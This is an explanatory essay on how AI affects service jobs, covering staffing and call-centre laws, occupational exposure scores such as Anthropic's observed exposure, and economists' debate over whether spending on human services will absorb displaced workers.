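Japan requires care homes to have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, so a home can't use robots to go below that ratio unless the government changes the rule. Since 2024, the government has required only 0.9 workers for every three residents at some private homes that use monitoring sensors and meet other conditions, so a home with 90 residents could go from 30 workers to 27.

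The United States has moved away from staffing minimums for other reasons. A 2024 federal rule would have required 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. Nursing homes objected that they couldn't find or pay the staff, Congress blocked enforcement until 2034, and the government repealed the rule in December 2025. An older requirement for round-the-clock nursing cover remains, and many states set their own minimums.

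Minimum staffing rules for care homes make sense because families rarely see how many people are on duty at night. But the rules cover the number of workers rather than the quality of care, and a home that can't recruit enough staff may have to close beds.

### Protecting customers or protecting jobs

Spain's law protects customers rather than jobs in Spain, since a good worker in Manila could satisfy it if she spoke the customer's language. She wouldn't satisfy the American bill, which also protects domestic jobs. CBS News reports that Gallego wants both to let callers reach a person and to protect the roughly three million Americans who work in call centres.

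The argument for protecting customers is that they can't easily change companies in the middle of a problem. Someone with a wrong electricity bill has to deal with the company that sent it, and the company doesn't bear the loss when she spends a morning dealing with a bot. The objection is that all customers pay for the staff on standby, including those who would rather use the machine. A right to reach a person seems worth that cost for electricity or banking, but much less so for ordering pizza.

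Rules that protect jobs rest on a different argument, that workers shouldn't bear all the losses from a change that benefits everyone else. Many people who leave call centres end up with lower pay. But these rules help only workers whose jobs the law names, and customers pay for the human service even if they don't want it. Wage insurance or paid retraining would help displaced workers without keeping people on calls that a machine handles well.

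| Occupation | Rule that keeps people in the work | What employers can still automate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | Right to a person in Spain; only proposed at federal level in the US | Calls from customers who don't ask for a person |
| Telemarketers | US consent rule for AI voices | Calls to people who have consented |
| Therapists | Licensing in Illinois and a few other states | Scheduling, billing and some note-taking |
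| Nursing-home workers | Staffing minimums in Japan and many US states | Paperwork and monitoring, with staff above the minimum at risk |
| Home care aides | Usually no staffing ratio | Reminders and check-in calls |
| Receptionists, private tutors, cashiers and waiters | Usually none | Any task the technology can do |

Lawmakers could also reserve the work in the last row for people. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so its filling stations still employ attendants for a task that customers do themselves in nearly every other state. Oregon relaxed a similar ban in 2023. Such laws can keep people in a job for decades after technology makes them unnecessary, but only as long as voters are willing to pay for it.

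## Measuring exposure, and which jobs rank highest

Where no law reserves a job for people, its exposure to AI depends mainly on its tasks. Researchers' many rankings of jobs by exposure differ sharply on work that consists of dealing with people. A famous 2013 ranking rated waiters much easier to automate than call-centre workers, but recent rankings put call-centre workers near the top.

### How researchers build a score

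Most rankings start from O*NET, a US government database that lists about 19,000 tasks in roughly 900 occupations. A researcher, a paid participant or a language model rates each task from 0, if AI is no help, to 1, if AI could do the task or greatly speed it up. The job's score is the average rating, with each task weighted by the share of working time it takes:

exposure = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + wₙsₙ

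Here, s is a task's rating and w is the share of the worker's time spent on it. A worker who spends 60 percent of the day on tasks rated 1, 20 percent on tasks rated 0.5 and the rest on tasks rated 0 has an exposure of 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The result depends mostly on the question the raters answer, and on the rule they follow for tasks that involve another person.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

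In the mid-2000s the economist Alan Blinder studied which American jobs could move abroad. He divided services into those that someone has to deliver in person and those that can be delivered electronically with little loss of quality. The division didn't depend on skill. He classed taxi drivers and airline pilots as safe from offshoring, and typists and security analysts as vulnerable to it.

Blinder estimated that employers could move 22 to 29 percent of US jobs offshore. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) points out that a decade later, employment in most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate. Employers often had no good reason to move the jobs that could be moved.

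The distinction between remote and in-person work is still useful, because work that a person in Manila can do by telephone doesn't require anyone on site. But the boundary can shift. A few New York restaurants have used cashiers in the Philippines who appear on a screen, although the job had seemed clearly in-person.

For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a program to extend those labels to 702 occupations, using nine O*NET ratings of things they believed computers were bad at. Four of the nine measured social intelligence: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. Frey and Osborne concluded that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation.

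Total US employment instead grew by 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Frey and Osborne were estimating what would be technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two, so this growth doesn't refute their forecast. Their ranking is easier to judge. They put the probability of automation at 99 percent for telemarketers, which looks right so far, but at 94 percent for waiters and only 55 percent for customer service representatives. Waiter jobs are still expected to grow, while the number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8 percent in the year to May 2025, as Gizmodo reports.

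The ranking was wrong because AI became able to hold a conversation before robots could carry plates through a crowded room. Frey and Osborne accepted much of this in a 2023 reappraisal. They argued that language models had weakened the social-intelligence barrier to automation in remote interactions, but that meeting in person would keep its value. Their view is close to Blinder's distinction between services that can be delivered remotely and those that must be delivered in person.

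### Scores made for language models

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task got 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Human raters and GPT-4 both scored the tasks.

Their instructions told raters to give 0 to any task that needs a high degree of human interaction, such as an in-person demonstration, and to final decisions that affect people's livelihoods, such as hiring. This rule combines physical presence, human identity and human responsibility without measuring any of them. A rater who took it literally would give 0 to a call about a wrong bill, because the call consists entirely of human interaction.

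Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans measured exposure by abilities rather than tasks. They asked paid online participants whether each of ten uses of AI, such as speech recognition or translation, was related to abilities that jobs require. Telemarketers ranked first in their version for language models, since the job is nearly all talking and listening. The method doesn't account for customers who want to deal with a person.

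A Microsoft team led by Kiran Tomlinson matched people's conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to broad work activities that many occupations share, such as giving information to customers. This method can produce odd results. An early version ranked passenger attendants third for exposure, although their job can include evacuating a train, which a chatbot can't do. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the final version also separates physical tasks from others.

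The Bureau's exposure categories draw on all three of these measures, plus one from Anthropic and one that used GPT-3.5 to rate tasks. The Bureau converts each score into a rank to put them on one scale, then takes the middle rank. But the three measures of what AI could do assume the technology of mid-2023 at the latest. The "very high" category for customer service representatives therefore does not reflect the large improvement in voice agents in 2026.

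### How well the scores match actual use

Scores like these only partly predict how workers use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed American workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did with AI. Depending on the measure, exposure scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores predicted, possibly because of privacy rules. Use was lowest in personal service jobs and in tasks that involve direct contact with people or equipment.

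This survey asks workers about the AI they use, so it misses service work that AI does without them, such as calls that a voice agent answers by itself. A call centre could automate half its calls, and its remaining staff could still truthfully report that they never use AI.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory designed "observed exposure" to capture that kind of automation. They count a task only if Eloundou and colleagues judged that a language model could speed it up and if, according to Anthropic's records, enough people use its model Claude for the task at work. They give full weight to tasks that users hand over completely and half weight to tasks where Claude only helps. They then average across tasks, weighting each by working time. The March 2026 scores use records from August and November 2025.

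Suppose a support worker spends 50 percent of her time on billing questions that companies have Claude answer automatically, 30 percent on letters that people draft with Claude's help, and 20 percent on tasks for which people hardly use Claude. Her exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65, or 65 percent.

Customer service representatives ranked second in exposure among about 800 occupations, at 70.1 percent, according to Nicastro in *Anthropic Finds Customer Service Reps Among Jobs Most Vulnerable to AI*. Computer programmers ranked first at 74.5 percent, and data entry keyers third at 67.1 percent. Computer support specialists, whose work also involves answering questions, ranked tenth at 46.8 percent.

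The 70.1 percent is not the share of customer service calls that AI handles, because a task counts as covered once AI use for it passes a threshold, whether a few companies have automated it or nearly all have. The tasks are also very broad. The leading one for customer service, conferring with customers to provide information, take orders and handle complaints, includes everything from opening hours to a disputed bill. Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might* reports that automated help with payments and billing is a major part of the traffic from companies that build Claude into their own software. Enough of that traffic could make the whole task count as covered, including complaints that people still handle.

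At the other end, 30 percent of workers had zero exposure because Claude was used too rarely for their tasks. They include cooks, dishwashers, bartenders and lifeguards. A job can also score zero because the work is done with another company's AI. McDonald's new drive-through agent runs on Google's technology, so its orders wouldn't appear in Anthropic's records.

Even in exposed fields, use was far below what Eloundou and colleagues considered possible. In computer and mathematical jobs, language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks, but observed exposure was 33 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory hadn't seen Claude authorise drug refills, for example, though a model could speed up that task in theory. Legal limits and the need for a person to check the result may explain gaps like this.

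### The link with official job forecasts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth projection for 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 points of observed exposure. Eloundou and colleagues' measure alone showed no such link. Massenkoff and McCrory take this as some validation of their score, though they call the relationship slight.

The link between exposure and projected job growth is slight. An occupation with 70 percent exposure would grow 4.2 percentage points less over the decade than one with none. In the newer projections, customer service jobs trail the average for all jobs by 8.8 points, so exposure accounts for less than half of that gap.

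The two sets of figures also aren't independent, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses estimates of AI exposure to help choose which occupations to research for its projections. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) gives case studies of how the bureau built AI into the 2023–33 edition. Some of the link may have nothing to do with AI. Peck and Davis (2026), in *Here are the top-growing jobs in the country*, report that home health and personal care aides are expected to add 847,300 jobs by 2035, about one in seven of all new jobs. The main reason is an ageing population, but this growth still strengthens the correlation because language models can do little of the aides' work.

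Most importantly, a score's agreement with a forecast doesn't show that it matches what actually happened. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves note that the government's past forecasts got the direction right but added little beyond what extending earlier trends would have shown.

Bick and colleagues point out that a program that sorts chats into O*NET tasks usually can't tell what job the user has, so it puts many chats into a few generic tasks. More than 15 percent of chats in OpenAI's data were classified as editing written material, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. Measures based on chats with Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot agreed poorly, with correlations below 0.4. This may be less of a problem for customer service, because software that answers billing questions for a company is almost certainly doing a customer service representative's work.

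Anthropic (2026) added a survey of about 9,700 Claude users in June. Respondents thought AI could do more of their work than observed exposure implied. Those with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 points lower than newcomers did, and were more likely to say AI would never build trust or manage people. But about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, and only 12 percent were women, so the survey is a poor guide to what receptionists or care workers think.

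In November, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reported on interviews at 58 companies using Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, the same pattern as in the payroll data on young workers.

### Scoring human qualities

Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon started from five groups of human capabilities, which MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI’s shortcomings* lists as empathy, presence, opinion (including judgement and ethics), creativity, and hope (including leadership), or EPOCH for short. Loaiza and Rigobon sorted O*NET's tasks into 750 clusters and scored each cluster for these capabilities, for the risk of automation, and for the potential for AI to help.

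Tasks with high EPOCH scores were associated with employment growth between 2016 and 2024, while tasks at high risk of automation and tasks where AI could help workers were both associated with job losses. The link with growth was strongest for hope, followed by opinion, which Loaiza connects with the many senior managers in rich economies. The results are therefore weaker evidence of job growth for nurses and carers than the word "empathy" suggests.

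The scores may also be circular, because Loaiza and Rigobon picked capabilities that they believed AI lacked. A high score therefore can't show that AI lacks them. The employment data provide an outside test, but most of the data come from years before AI could hold a decent conversation. The number of managers and nurses could have grown for other reasons.

*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) tests whether existing exposure scores treat human contact as a barrier to AI. Wong averaged ten O*NET ratings, including caring for others, persuasion, negotiation and working directly with the public, into a "relational" index for 746 occupations. More relational jobs had higher exposure scores, although they should have had lower ones if the scores treated human contact as a barrier. The index had a correlation of 0.40 with Eloundou and colleagues' measure, and 0.48 and 0.54 with Felten and colleagues'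 two measures.

Wong argues that these measures mostly reflect how much thinking a job requires, and that jobs requiring more thinking often involve more contact with people. When he compared jobs of similar cognitive complexity, the link between human contact and exposure nearly vanished for Eloundou and colleagues' measure (a coefficient of 0.05) and shrank to 0.10 and 0.22 for the others. A nurse and a paralegal can therefore get similar exposure scores even though their relational scores are far apart. The 0.05 coefficient rises to about 0.15 under a narrower definition of cognitive complexity, so its exact size is uncertain, but in no version is more human contact associated with lower exposure.

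Frey and Osborne's older score does fall as relational content rises, with a correlation of −0.58. But they had assumed that social intelligence is a barrier to automation when they built the score, so this result follows from their assumption.

Wong's own index has a similar weakness. It groups customer service representatives with nurses and teachers as relational workers because they deal with the public and resolve conflicts. But O*NET's ratings measure how important contact is to the job, and customers may not mind if a machine provides it. In Wong's opening example, a chatbot does the work of these representatives. IKEA's Billie resolved about 47 percent of customer inquiries within two years, and the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants.

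He also argues that part of human work is permanently safe because AI has no experience of its own to learn from, such as the feeling of noticing that a pupil has given up. His economic model assumes that AI lacks this experience and that nothing can replace it in some tasks, and it follows from these assumptions that AI can never do those tasks. The experiments in which people felt more heard by an AI's words than by a stranger's are weak evidence against the assumptions.

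Researchers could avoid the circularity by publishing scores for human qualities now and checking them against employment in 2030, or by scoring only what trials have measured.

### What robots add

Exposure scores based on what language models can do are low for physical work, but that work is safe only as long as robots can't do it cheaply. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three quarters of physical tasks, which take up 34 percent of US working hours, but mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, while nursing is not, because robots can do little of it even in tightly controlled settings.

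Cost is a bigger barrier, because robots are cheap enough to compete with people in just 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices keep falling at past rates, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports that even a further 20 percent fall in prices would raise the share to only 0.8 percent of working time. The 40-year estimate shows how far robots are from competing on price today, but it is less reliable as a prediction of when they will, because a sudden drop in the price of humanoid robots would greatly shorten it.

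### A receptionist and a home care aide, scored

The table gives scores for a clinic receptionist and a home care aide, based on invented but plausible shares of time. The "language only" rating measures whether AI with ordinary office software could supply the words. The last rating also reflects bodily presence, human identity, human responsibility, and whether AI can hold a live conversation.

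| Task | Share of time | Language only | All four needs | What lowers the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Receptionist** | | | | |
| Calls and bookings | 60% | 1 | 1 | — |
| Check-ins and records | 20% | 1 | 1 | — |
| Calming worried patients | 5% | 1 | 0.5 | Human identity, for some patients |
| Making exceptions to rules | 5% | 1 | 0 | Human responsibility |
| Watching the room, taking deliveries | 10% | 0 | 0 | Bodily presence |
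| **Total** | 100% | **90%** | **82.5%** | |
| **Home care aide** | | | | |
| Washing, dressing and moving the client | 35% | 0 | 0 | Bodily presence |
| Cooking, cleaning and shopping | 30% | 0 | 0 | Bodily presence |
| Company and conversation | 15% | 1 | 0.5 | Human identity, for some clients |
| Noticing illness and deciding whom to call | 10% | 0.5 | 0 | Bodily presence and responsibility |
| Reminders | 5% | 1 | 1 | — |
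| Notes and messages | 5% | 1 | 1 | — |
| **Total** | 100% | **30%** | **17.5%** | |

The receptionist's score hardly drops, because the needs that only a person can meet take up little of her time. Before voice agents worked, her score would have been 20 percent, because calls and calming patients both require live conversation and would have been rated 0. A small clinic would still need her at the desk even though her score is now 82.5 percent.

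Whether the worker is human matters more to the aide's score than to the receptionist's. The aide's score would be 10 percent if no client accepted company from a machine and 25 percent if every client did. Under the same two assumptions, the receptionist's score varies only between 80 and 85 percent.

The formula also assumes people do one task at a time. In the Australian nursing homes, workers did nearly two thirds of their talking while doing something else. If that holds for the aide, a voice agent would free only about a third of the time listed for conversation, and her score would fall from 17.5 percent to about 12.5. A robot that could do the housework would raise the original score to 47.5 percent, a much bigger change than any improvement in voice agents could produce.

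### Who holds the most exposed jobs

Across the whole economy, the most exposed workers are better paid than the least exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the top quarter of workers by observed exposure with the 30 percent who had none, using data from just before ChatGPT's release. The exposed group earned 47 percent more and was 16 percentage points more likely to be female. Graduate degrees were also more common in the exposed group, at 17.4 percent compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group.

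That description fits programmers and financial analysts better than service workers. Customer service representatives earn about $6,000 a year less than the median for all jobs, and they have less to fall back on if they lose work. Programmers' high salaries raise the average for the group that includes both occupations.

Other research also finds women more exposed. In high-income countries, 8.5 percent of women's jobs are highly exposed, compared with 3.9 percent of men's, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Women do most office and reception work, which probably accounts for much of the difference. But they also do most care work, so they hold many of the safest service jobs too.

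The same review puts highly exposed jobs at 5.5 percent of employment in high-income countries and 0.4 percent in low-income ones. National averages can mislead, since a country with few exposed jobs overall may still have a city that depends on call centres.

### Service jobs from most to least exposed

The table ranks fifteen kinds of service work by how much of the job AI could take over, taking all four needs into account. The order is a judgement based on the trials, deployments and projections described earlier, and neighbouring jobs could easily swap places. Customer service appears twice because routine requests and disputes differ so much.

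Telemarketing ranks first even though people buy much less from a caller that discloses it is an AI. If an AI call costs a tenth as much as a human call and sells a fifth as much, each sale costs half as much, provided the company can legally call enough people. Therapists are the hardest to rank. Their work is almost all conversation, so their jobs depend on clients and lawmakers continuing to want human therapists.

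| Job | Needs that still favour a person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | Human identity; US consent rules | Jobs projected to fall 21% by 2035 |
| Switchboard operators | Almost none | Jobs projected to fall 26% by 2035 |
| Customer service, routine requests | Few | One bank's chat platform resolves almost nine in ten conversations |
| Homework helpers and adult test-preparation tutors | Human identity, for learners who lack motivation | AI tutors matched human tutors over an hour of exam practice |
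| Drive-through order takers | Live conversation, for unusual orders | AI completed 64% of orders on test visits in 2026 |
| Recruiters who screen applicants | Human responsibility for the job offer | AI interviews led to slightly more hires |
| Customer service, disputes | Live conversation and human responsibility | A leading voice agent passed 20% of hard banking calls at the first attempt |
| Debt collectors | Human identity, if promises to a machine feel less binding | Four days of calls from an older AI still reduced repayment a year later |
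| Cashiers | Bodily presence, mainly to prevent theft | Jobs projected to fall 6.5%, though some shops have removed self-checkouts |
| Receptionists | Bodily presence, for part of each hour | Voice agents handle simple bookings, but small offices still need someone at the desk |
| Therapists | Human identity; human responsibility where the law requires a licence | People rate the same words as less empathic when they think an AI wrote them |
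| School tutors | Bodily presence and human identity, to keep pupils working | Many pupils given an AI tutor barely used it |
| Waiters | Bodily presence; human identity in expensive restaurants | Jobs projected to grow 2% despite ordering tablets |
| Childcare workers | Bodily presence, human identity and human responsibility | Among the jobs Americans find it most repugnant to give to AI |
| Home care and nursing-home aides | Bodily presence in most tasks | Washing, meals, toilet visits and transport took about three quarters of staff time with residents in one home |

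## Whether spending on human service will replace the jobs lost

New jobs in services that still need a person, such as childcare and home care, could make up for some of those lost in call centres and offices if AI makes other things cheaper and people spend the savings on these services. Alex Imas expects this to happen in rich countries, and some shift of this kind is likely. But the new jobs may pay badly, and their number depends largely on who receives the gains from AI and how much governments spend on care.

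### Imas's argument

In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers had farm jobs, and now fewer than 2 percent do. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent more of their money on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers moved into those industries. Imas thinks AI will cause a similar shift by making many goods and routine services cheap. People's pay will then buy more, and they will spend a larger share of it on services that they value partly because a human provides them. Employers can't automate the human part without removing what customers are paying for, so they will have to hire people.

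Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which includes care, teaching, therapy, hospitality and crafts. He says these fields employ nearly 50 million Americans, which would be about 29 percent of all jobs. That probably overstates how many jobs depend on the worker being human, because it seems to count whole industries. For example, a hospital's billing clerks work in health care, but few patients would mind if software sent the bills.

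Imas's evidence about spending comes from comparing rich and poor households. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend relatively more on things that take a lot of labour to produce. But customers don't necessarily care whether a person does that work. A restaurant meal takes a lot of labour partly because nobody has automated the kitchen, and many diners might not mind an automated one.

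Imas expects demand for human service to keep growing, since people want things partly because others can't have them, and that desire is harder to satisfy than the need for food. In experiments he ran with Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that a randomly chosen group couldn't get it. His art-print study suggests that human-made things satisfy the desire for exclusivity better than AI-made ones.

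He doesn't claim that labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers rather than owners, will stay at its current level, and it may shrink even while the relational sector grows. He also says his argument applies best to rich countries, because poorer ones have built their economies on producing commodities for them. This is a serious problem for call-centre workers in poorer countries. When a bank in Ohio automates its helpline in Manila, the savings go to the bank or its American customers, who may well spend them in American restaurants.

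### Baumol's cost disease and the income effect

Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, makes human services more expensive relative to other things. Washing and dressing a frail client takes an aide about as long as it did in the 1960s, while a factory worker now produces far more in an hour. As factories raise pay, care employers have to raise it too or lose their staff. If families don't cut back much on care, it takes up a larger share of their spending, even though they receive no more of it. Baumol expected in 1967 that such costs in schools and hospitals would keep pushing up city budgets, according to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026).

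The income effect would shift spending even if relative prices stayed the same. A family whose income doubles doesn't usually eat twice as much bread, but it may hire a tutor or eat out more often. The research review *AI and jobs* notes that households want more health care as they get richer, though they may not want more cars or fridges.

Imas relies mainly on the income effect. He cites *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2017), which estimates that the income effect explains over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors. The paper covers farming, manufacturing and services in 39 countries since the Second World War. Its 2020 version lowers the figure to over 73 percent. Income effects account for 98 percent of the predicted shift in jobs between farming and manufacturing, and for 73 percent of the shift between manufacturing and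 services if any overlap with price effects counts as a price effect. Timo Boppart, using US data and a different model of demand, found that prices and incomes mattered about equally.

These estimates may be a poor guide to the next shift. For the Netherlands in 2000, Comin and colleagues put the income elasticity of services at 1.04, meaning that spending on services rises by 1.04 percent when total spending rises by 1 percent. If services start at 60 percent of spending and the total doubles, their share rises only to about 62 percent (60 × 2^0.04). Imas's argument therefore requires spending on the relational sector to respond much more strongly to income than spending on services as a whole. Comin and colleagues' main estimates don't test whether it does, because they group all services together.

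### A two-sector example

Suppose a town has 100 workers who each earn $1,000 a week and spend all of it. Together they spend $70,000 on goods and routine services ("goods" for short) and $30,000 on human services such as care and teaching. Prices cover only wages, so 70 people produce goods and 30 provide human services.

AI halves the labour needed to produce goods, and their price falls by half. Everyone who loses a job finds another at the same pay.

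| | Units of goods bought | Spent on goods | Spent on human services | Workers in human services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 70 | $70,000 | $30,000 | 30 |
| After AI, same mix of purchases | 108 | $54,000 | $46,000 | 46 |
| After AI, mix changes as people get richer | 84 | $42,000 | $58,000 | 58 |

If people keep buying goods and human services in the same proportions, they can afford 54 percent more of both. The share of spending that goes to human services still rises from 30 to 46 percent because goods have become cheaper and human services haven't, which is Baumol's effect. If people use their higher real income to buy only 20 percent more goods and spend the rest on human services, the income effect raises that share further, to 58 percent. But if they buy twice as many goods, they spend $70,000 on them as before, and nobody changes jobs.

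The result is very different if a few owners keep the gains. Suppose the companies leave their prices unchanged, dismiss 35 workers and pay the $35,000 saved each week to two owners. If the owners spent it all on human services, they could hire all 35 people at their old pay. If they spent $5,000 on human services and put the other $30,000 into land and computing power, they would create only five jobs. If all 35 people looked for work in human services anyway, they and the 30 workers already there would share $35,000 a week, or about $540 each. Pay would then fall further, because people who earn less also buy less.

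Imas takes this danger seriously. In an earlier essay he showed how an economy could shrink if the owners already had all they wanted and displaced workers had no money. He now thinks the desire for exclusive things makes such a collapse less likely, because the owners would always want more. That desire may keep them spending, but the money could go to beachfront land instead of human services such as teaching.

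*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) rejects as a fallacy the hope that companies will have to keep employing people so that somebody can buy their products. Machines could produce goods for other machines to use, and people could buy things with income from capital or government benefits.

### Live music as a test

In his essay for EIG, Adam Ozimek uses musicians as his main historical case. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, and the player piano, which needed no pianist, followed in 1895. When films with recorded music arrived in 1927, the Music Defense League spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music". Bars still pay bands to play, even bad ones. The United States now has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850.

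A reader objected in the comments that since 1900 the population has grown by a factor of more than 4.5 and the number of musicians by a factor of only 2.5. That means the number of musicians per person has fallen by about 45 percent. The per-person figure is the better measure here because the question is what share of workers live music can employ. Americans became much richer over the same period and recorded music became almost free, so by Imas's reasoning that figure should have risen. Spending on live music may have held up better than employment, since one star can now fill a stadium.

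The economist Philip Trammell shows why a preference for human performers could still, in theory, come to dominate spending. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which he wrote, starts from a simple formula for a person's wellbeing:

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

In this model, each person consumes K units of machine-made goods and L units of human service. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 points of wellbeing and human service only 1, so the preference for human service is mild. But each extra machine-made good adds less wellbeing than the one before, and prices depend on how much one more unit adds, so machine-made goods become cheaper relative to human service as K grows. If L stays at 1, the share of spending that goes to human service rises from 9 percent when K is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

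Trammell doesn't expect spending on human service to replace the lost jobs, because machines will make new kinds of goods as well as more of the existing ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones instead. Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of the US economy, and the sector's wages less than 0.6 percent. If AI speeds up invention, it could keep producing new things that people would rather buy than human service.

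Hubmer's research supports both sides of this question. Richer households buy more labour-intensive goods and services, but Trammell points out that labour's share of US income has fallen anyway, because new technology gave capital more uses.

Imas replies that artists and performers are a small part of the relational sector, and that care, education and hospitality already employ far more people. He also sees the decline of craft work as one stage in a longer process. Families on tight budgets bought machine-made shirts, but once basics are cheap enough, people may again pay for human involvement.

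He is right that performers are too narrow a group. But care and teaching have employed so many people mainly because machines couldn't do the work, so their past growth doesn't show how much customers would pay for a person to do it once machines can.

### What the new jobs would pay

People who lose their jobs to AI could crowd into human services and push down pay there. Under Baumol's cost disease, care workers' pay rose because factories and offices competed for the same people. If AI does much of the office work, care employers will face less competition for workers.

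If half of US customer service representatives lost their jobs, about 1.3 million people would need other work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects only about 847,000 new jobs for home care aides by 2035. At current medians, a representative who became an aide would earn about 20 percent less, and the extra applicants could push pay lower still. The first applicants might not lower wages, because many care employers can't fill their posts. But most of these posts are vacant because the pay is low and the work is hard, so they would be a poor alternative for someone leaving an office job.

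*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the long run. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, models an economy in which AI could do any work given enough computing power. People might still work in hospitality and live performance, because growth doesn't depend on this work and computing power has better uses. But so many people would be available for it that wages would stay below the cost of automating it. In the model, labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power grows.

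Restrepo doesn't expect workers as a group to become poorer in absolute terms. They could still produce things together without AI, so total wages shouldn't fall below their level before AI. This reasoning can fail if workers need land or energy that AI companies also want, although AI may help expand the supply of both. Particular workers can still end up worse off even if total wages rise.

His wage ceiling also assumes that a good enough machine can always make up for the missing "human touch". He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked that touch, and few would. But a bereaved family that wants a human chaplain may refuse even the best machine, in which case the ceiling wouldn't apply to the chaplain's pay.

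Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* reports that employment among US travel agents is more than 60 percent below its peak during the dot-com boom. The remaining agents sell advice and luxury trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025.

The same essay argues that most surviving jobs will be outside the relational sector, in work whose tasks are too costly to separate. A manager at a Chinese customer service company said that splitting routine questions from delicate ones would require constant switching between AI and people. Some call handlers may keep their jobs for this reason, but the job cuts at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia suggest that others won't.

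Ozimek proposes a wage subsidy, in which the government tops up low wages. Workers earn more, and employers can afford to create more jobs. The subsidy works only if some demand for human work remains, which he thinks the human touch guarantees. He also favours redistributing income. He thinks AI-driven growth would supply the money and the obstacle is political, but political opposition to redistribution is strong in the United States.

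### Whether people will keep choosing people

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that survive only because customers want a human, even though a machine could do them better and more cheaply. These jobs last only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human and can afford to pay one. If there are too few such jobs, competition for them could push wages below what a person needs to live on.

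The EU's disclosure rule now helps customers tell AI agents from people. It is much less certain that customers will still prefer people in twenty years. The sales-call experiment suggests the preference may fade as people get used to AI, but the preference persisted in a test with a newer model, and moral objections may last longer. Repeating the label experiment every few years with children and adults would show whether people who grow up with AI agents care less about being served by a person.

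Being served by a person also takes the customer's time, and people don't get more time as they get richer. Trammell gives the example of rich passengers who prefer a driverless taxi and wouldn't ride with a human driver even for free. Similarly, someone might skip a tour with a pleasant human guide for entertainment that is much better in every other way.

Services that people buy for status may employ fewer people than Imas hopes, because they lose their appeal if everyone has them. The United States has roughly 130 million households. If each household in the richest 1 percent hired one more full-time helper, that would create 1.3 million jobs, enough to replace the jobs of half of customer service representatives. To replace a tenth of all American jobs, each of these households would need to hire 13 more helpers.

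Rich people can also compete for status without hiring anyone, by buying sports teams and companies or comparing fortunes. Trammell expects wealth to concentrate among those who prefer to compete this way.

Imas's argument has a gap. His experiments on exclusivity concern things like art prints, while most of the 50 million jobs in his argument are in ordinary services such as schools and hospitals. Few people gain status from having a home care aide, so demand for aides has to come from need and ability to pay.

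### When the government is the customer

In Europe, governments pay for much of health care and education out of taxes, so customers having more money doesn't automatically lead to more jobs for nurses and teachers. *Who cares for care workers?* (2026) describes a "care trilemma" in which European countries must balance how many people they serve, what they can afford and how good the jobs are. A government short of money can hold down care workers' pay even when families want more care.

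AI could make public services harder to fund, because European countries tax labour more heavily than capital. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues model automation that shifts income from workers to owners. In their main scenario for the European Union, the economy grows by 12 percent, but the yearly budget deficit still rises by nearly 1 percent of economic output if tax rates stay the same and public services keep up with what people want. Almost all of the increase comes from the weaker tax base, while Baumol's cost disease adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

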